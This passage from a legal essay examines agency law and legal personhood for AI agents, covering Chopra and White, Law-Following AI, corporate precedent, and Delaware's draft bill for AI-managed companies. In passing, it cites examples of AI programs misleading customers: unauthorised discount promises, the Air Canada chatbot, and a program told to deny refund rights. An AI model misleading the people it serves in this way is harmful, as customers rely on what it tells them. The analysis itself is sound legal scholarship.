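Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would therefore use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and leave much of the prevention to engineers. They rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to send requests to one another. The shop's payment system could reject any order with a discount above 10 per cent, whatever the chat program had told the customer. Unlike a clerk, who can ignore a rule, the program could not make the payment system accept the order. This would stop the sale, but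 the program could still promise the discount. A customer offered 15 per cent in writing may still insist on it, and Air Canada's chatbot caused harm simply by giving information.

Chopra's proposal borrows agency law's rules on authority and attribution, which govern dealings between the company and its customers, but leaves out most of the rules on the agent's own conduct. This omission is defensible if the company has good reason to control its program, as it does when it has to honour the discounts the program offers.

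### The 2012 symposium

Several specialists discussed these difficulties at the Concurring Opinions symposium on Chopra and White's book. Frank Pasquale organised the symposium, and Chopra announced in *Concurring Opinions Online Symposium on A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2012) that it would run from 14 to 16 February. DeMott, Andrea Matwyshyn and Ian Kerr discussed the book's practical proposals. The details of their comments come from Chopra, who was defending his own book.

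He reports that DeMott thought agency law an inexact fit for programs but called the attempt "lively and ingenious". That is friendlier than her article suggests, but the two are compatible, since she could admire an argument for changing a rule and still hold that the current rule excludes programs.

Matwyshyn examined the chapter on contracts in detail. Chopra acknowledged the force of her criticisms and replied by expanding on the economic reasons for treating a program as distinct from the people who make or deploy it. This is a better argument than the essay's claim that a program is not a tool. If separating the program from its deployer leads companies to set sensible limits and customers to notice them, that is a reason to do it, whether or not the program is a tool. But a company could also use the separation to avoid liability for what its program tells customers, as Air Canada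 tried to do.

Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained that the book relied too heavily on old legal categories, though he thought gradual change through the courts was the best way to proceed. His essay on the university's website helps explain the complaint. In it, he recalls advising the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, around 2000, on whether computers can make contracts. He argued unsuccessfully that electronic agents were more than instruments. He later proposed dealing with them through agency law, and he credits Chopra and White with developing the idea "with much greater precision and care". He still worries that contracts made by machines undermine the idea of a contract as an agreement between people. Agency law doesn't resolve this worry, because it can determine who has to pay for the chair but can't show that the buyer and seller ever agreed on its price.

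### Legal duties for programs

Chopra's legal agents would have powers but no duties of their own. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents duties without making them legal persons. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law attributes actions to it and imposes duties on it. They argue that rights and duties need not go together, since the law already protects young children and people in comas while imposing few or no duties on them. An AI agent would, conversely, have duties but no rights.

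O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal differs from Chopra's when the principal is the wrongdoer. Suppose the shop's manager instructs the chat program to tell customers, falsely, that they have no right to a refund. Under Chopra's proposal, the program would be acting within its instructions, and the shop would be liable afterwards if anyone found out. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse such orders. Their main fear is that governments will staff their offices with obedient programs. Legal immunities often make it hard to sue anyone in government after the event.

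O'Keefe and colleagues also answer the objection that a program is only a tool. After a stabbing, we blame the attacker and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. The example supports requiring manufacturers to fit such blades more than it supports the idea that the knife itself has a duty, because nothing happens to a knife that fails to retract. O'Keefe and colleagues partly accept this, since they would also require developers and principals to ensure that their agents follow the law.

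The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists Chopra and White's book among works with similar ideas. Chopra had touched on the subject in his 2010 essay, writing that programs with a higher legal status "must conform to the standards expected" of others who have it.

O'Keefe and colleagues also mention slavery, under which people had legal duties but no rights. They call it a troublesome exception and expressly reject it as a model. Because of this history, they ask whether a society could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents had become economically and socially important.

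## The corporation as a precedent for legal personhood

At the end of *Rights For Autonomous Artificial Agents?*, Chopra turns from legal agency to the more distant possibility of legal personhood. He answers the objection that programs are not human by arguing that the law has never treated being human as necessary or sufficient for personhood. His examples are corporations, which are legal persons, and women in nineteenth-century England, who were "not full persons" in law.

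Chopra infers that granting legal personhood is a practical decision. Lawmakers made corporations legal persons because this helped people do business, and in his view doing so did not "promote or elevate" corporations. If programs come to matter enough in social and economic life, the same reasoning could justify giving them limited personhood.

The corporate precedent answers the objection by showing that a legislature could make a program a legal person without contradiction. It doesn't show that a legislature should do so, because corporations have proved useful as legal persons and someone would still have to show that programs would be too.

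Chopra and White had given a longer list of precedents in 2004, including ships, temples, idols and dead people. They were also more exact about women's legal status, writing that before the middle of the nineteenth century, English law for most purposes gave a married woman no legal personality separate from her husband's.

### Usefulness and moral status

The example of married women fits badly with the conclusion Chopra draws from it, because convenience can explain why corporations are legal persons but is a poor explanation of why women are. English law was wrong to merge a wife's legal personality with her husband's because it ignored her own interests, and it would have been wrong even if the arrangement had been good for commerce.

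In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as corporations, and can abolish them. It recognises human beings as non-fictional persons because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity. Legal identity is the official recognition of a non-fictional person, and under international law it brings basic rights such as freedom from slavery. Chopra's limited personhood for programs is of the fictional kind, so the corporation is the relevant precedent for his argument.

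Whether legal status for programs would be useful is therefore a separate question from whether programs have moral status. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, notes that American corporations have constitutional rights such as freedom of speech, but that this does not show they have equivalent moral rights.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza argue from moral status, unlike Chopra. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, they say, there must be a relevant difference between them. They think that only psychological and social differences are relevant, so it does not matter whether a being is made of silicon. Some possible AIs would not differ from human beings in any relevant way, so they would deserve similar consideration.

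The argument concerns machines that reason like people and can feel joy and suffering. Such a machine would have a claim on us even if nobody profited from recognising it, but the argument would not help a shopping program without feelings. The conclusion is deliberately limited to possible AIs and leaves open which actual ones would qualify.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also consider the objection that destroying an AI is less serious than killing a person because its owner could restore it from a backup. They reply that somebody could build an AI as unique and fragile as a human being, but they accept that if an AI does have copies, this would probably affect what we owe it.

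Moral status would make it harder to justify switching a machine off. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even an AI with a right to continued existence could have a mandatory off-switch if the switch only suspended it and saved its state. Permanent deletion would be harder to defend. The limited personhood Chopra describes doesn't raise this problem, because a legislature that can create a fictional person can also provide for its dissolution.

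Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, which is mainly a question about competence, and whether it could claim the individual rights in the United States Constitution. Some opponents would say that an AI must lack something essential to a person, such as a soul or consciousness. Chopra and White report that Solum thought these arguments either would fail once jurors had experience with such machines or depended on values that a pluralistic society does not share.

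### When would a program qualify?

Chopra's test for personhood is whether an entity fits into social, political and economic life in a way that lets it "coherently be a subject of legal rulings". This test is hard to fail, because a court can rule coherently on almost anything once the law has settled who speaks for it and what property can be used to pay its debts. For example, Solum mentions an Indian case in which an appellate court appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol in a dispute over its custody.

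The essay also contains a stricter test, under which the law should change a program's status when that is "the only coherent understanding" of the program's social role. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Luna, an AI agent that runs a small shop in San Francisco, where it chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Luna might pass the looser test, since it has far more dealings with people than the shopping programs of 2010 had. It fails the stricter one, because an employee whose wages did not arrive could presumably sue the business behind the shop, and a court could make sense of Luna's role without making it a person.

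Chopra and White put more weight on relationships in their 2011 book. In a passage that Chopra quotes in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, they suggest that programs may become persons only if people form personal relationships with them, as they might with robots that provide medical care or companionship. This fits poorly with the corporate precedent, since corporations became legal persons without such relationships.

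Alexander and colleagues expect that some people will want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance. The law allows neither with an object. Marriage would be hard to accommodate without changing the robot's legal status. Inheritance would be easier, because many American states already let people leave money in trust for a pet's care without making the pet a legal person.

At the 2012 symposium on the book, several specialists doubted that the case for personhood was strong enough. According to Chopra, Sonia Katyal asked how it compared with the historical case for corporations. Ugo Pagallo accepted legal agency for programs but questioned several parts of the argument for personhood. Solum proposed a thought experiment about zombies, which in philosophy are beings that behave like people but have no experiences. Chopra answered with one of his own, asking how we would respond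 to extraterrestrials who petitioned for legal personhood.

James Grimmelmann observed in *Complex Systems and Law* (2012) that corporations are only one of the complex systems the law has to deal with. Nations, mobs, Wikipedia and markets also behave in ways that no single member decides. According to Chopra, Grimmelmann added in a later post that the law has other ways of handling complexity besides granting personhood.

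Katyal's and Grimmelmann's doubts are the most damaging, because both can accept that personhood is a practical matter and still ask what problem it would solve. Chopra replied that the book did not advocate personhood for the present. He thought courts might already be able to treat programs as persons when making contracts, but that legal agency would produce the same outcomes. This is a large concession, because there is little practical reason to go further as long as legal agency works equally well.

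*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which legal agency would not work. A program earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. The program has no principal to whom a court could attribute its acts.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. It could make an ownerless program liable for damage, for example, without giving it a vote. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize the program's money or stop it from running.

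Alexander and colleagues, by contrast, think the law in the ship cases gives the ship no standing of its own, and that the procedure is a way for a court to reach property whose owners are absent or unknown. If they are right, a court could seize the ownerless program's money without making the program a person. Personhood would be more useful if people wanted the program to keep running, since it would need to keep making contracts in its own name. Even then, the court might instead appoint somebody to take it over.

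### Could a program answer for its mistakes?

In Solum's thought experiment, a program first helps a human trustee manage investments for somebody else's benefit, then makes nearly all the decisions. Eventually, somebody setting up a trust appoints the program itself as trustee to save the human's fee. Solum asks how the program could be liable for its mistakes, given that it has no money and cannot go to prison.

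Solum proposes insurance to cover an AI trustee's carelessness, which might even cost less than insuring a human trustee. Theft is harder to insure against, because an insurer may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. Solum replies that the simple program he imagines could not steal, so nobody needs to deter it. He admits in a footnote that a sufficiently complex AI might commit a crime on its own initiative, and his reply does not cover that case.

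He also asks whether a program would have the judgment to be a trustee. In an example from trust law, a trustee has instructions to buy Imperial Russian government bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. A program that merely followed instructions would keep buying them. A program that reads the news would probably avoid this mistake today, but trustees also have to be fair to people with competing claims and decide when to settle a lawsuit. The law would not let a program serve only for easy trusts, since anyone who may be a trustee may serve for even the most complex trust.

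Chopra and White added practical conditions in 2004. A program would have a better claim to personhood if it could receive, hold and pay money, and stay solvent. It might also need an entry in what other scholars had called a "Turing register", a public register like the one for companies. Chopra and White noted the objection that such a register might cost more than it was worth.

A register would have to specify whether a program and its copies are one person or several, and neither answer is obviously right. Suppose one of a hundred linked copies of a shopping program owes a shop $4,000. If each copy is a separate person, the shop can collect only from the copy that placed the order, which its operator may have deleted. If all the copies are one person, a mistake by any of them could empty the account the others depend on.

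Chopra and White did not require a program to manage its affairs alone to be a legal person, pointing out that a corporation can act only through its agents. Their 2011 book distinguishes dependent legal persons, such as corporations and young children, which need somebody else to exercise some or all of their rights, from independent ones, such as most adults. The corporate precedent therefore best supports dependent personhood, with a human acting for the program in court and perhaps in business.

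### A company with no human manager

A corporation is also easier to control than a program because people run it. A director who ignores a court order may go to prison, which a program can't. Solum thought this difference might be smaller than it looks, because an AI could have owners and programmers just as a corporation has stockholders and directors. He has a point when those people supervise the AI closely. But programs seem to need their own legal status mainly when nobody supervises them, which is when they least resemble a corporation with human directors.

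Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may test this. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new kind of company managed by an AI agent without routine human supervision. According to GovTech, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said an AI probably could not start a limited liability company under existing rules because they require human involvement at various points.

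The company would be the legal person, able to own property, make contracts and go to court. The program would only manage it, much as Chopra's legal agent acts for a principal. Some of the draft's rules on attribution go further than Chopra's. Under one of them, the company is presumed to know any fact that its program "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its abilities and training. Chopra's test of knowledge was whether a program could use the information. If the program were a large language model, the presumption could cover an enormous number of facts that nobody had asked it about.

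The draft would meet most of Chopra and White's practical conditions. Each AIC would have to hold a minimum amount of cash set by the Secretary of State and enter its name in a public register. It would also need a representative with a staffed office in Delaware to receive legal papers. Because the register would identify the company and not the software, a creditor would not need to know how many copies of the program were working for the company.

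The company's single owner would not be liable for its debts, unless the owner underfunded it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that the new form would give injured parties a definite entity to claim against. Without it, they say, such businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

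In *Should AIs be people too?*, the Future of Life Institute fears that AI personhood would instead protect large firms. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when things went wrong. Requiring minimum capital only partly solves this, because if an AIC with $50,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims may recover very little. An ordinary limited company can leave its creditors in the same position, but the institute points out that such a company acts at the speed of the people directing it, whereas an AI system can be copied.

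Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, accept the comparison with corporations and take it as a warning. They think corporate rights have mainly served capital, at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Chopra writes that corporate personhood attended to human interests, but he does not consider that it may have served some people's interests much better than others'.

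Delaware would begin with a supervised 30-month trial. A committee would decide which companies to admit, and each would have to tell its customers it was part of a test. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. But Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that the plan's public advocates are not neutral. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the state's private partners. Quinn reports that the draft would exempt many of the companies' records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the results.

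On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about the idea, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the state's General Assembly.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose corporations with no humans in them, as well as personhood for AI programs. They argue that almost any rights for AI, including rights exercised through such a corporation, would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that leaves people without power. They would require human control over AI systems, a register of those systems, and records of the systems' decisions that people can read in court.

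A slippery slope argument needs some evidence that people will take the later steps, and the history of the corporation provides a little. American corporations now have constitutional rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, and Chopra and White themselves say that such protections were extended piecemeal. Corporations' rights grew even if Chopra is right that nobody set out to elevate them, and a limited personhood for programs could grow in the same way. A legislature could make this less likely by giving the new status an expiry date, as Delaware's draft does for its trial.

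Alexander and colleagues found in 2025 that the law treated AI systems as objects wherever their status had been decided, and Hoel and Aguirre count at least four American states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. Depending on its wording, such a ban might not stop a company like Delaware's, because the legal person would be the company, not the program that runs it.
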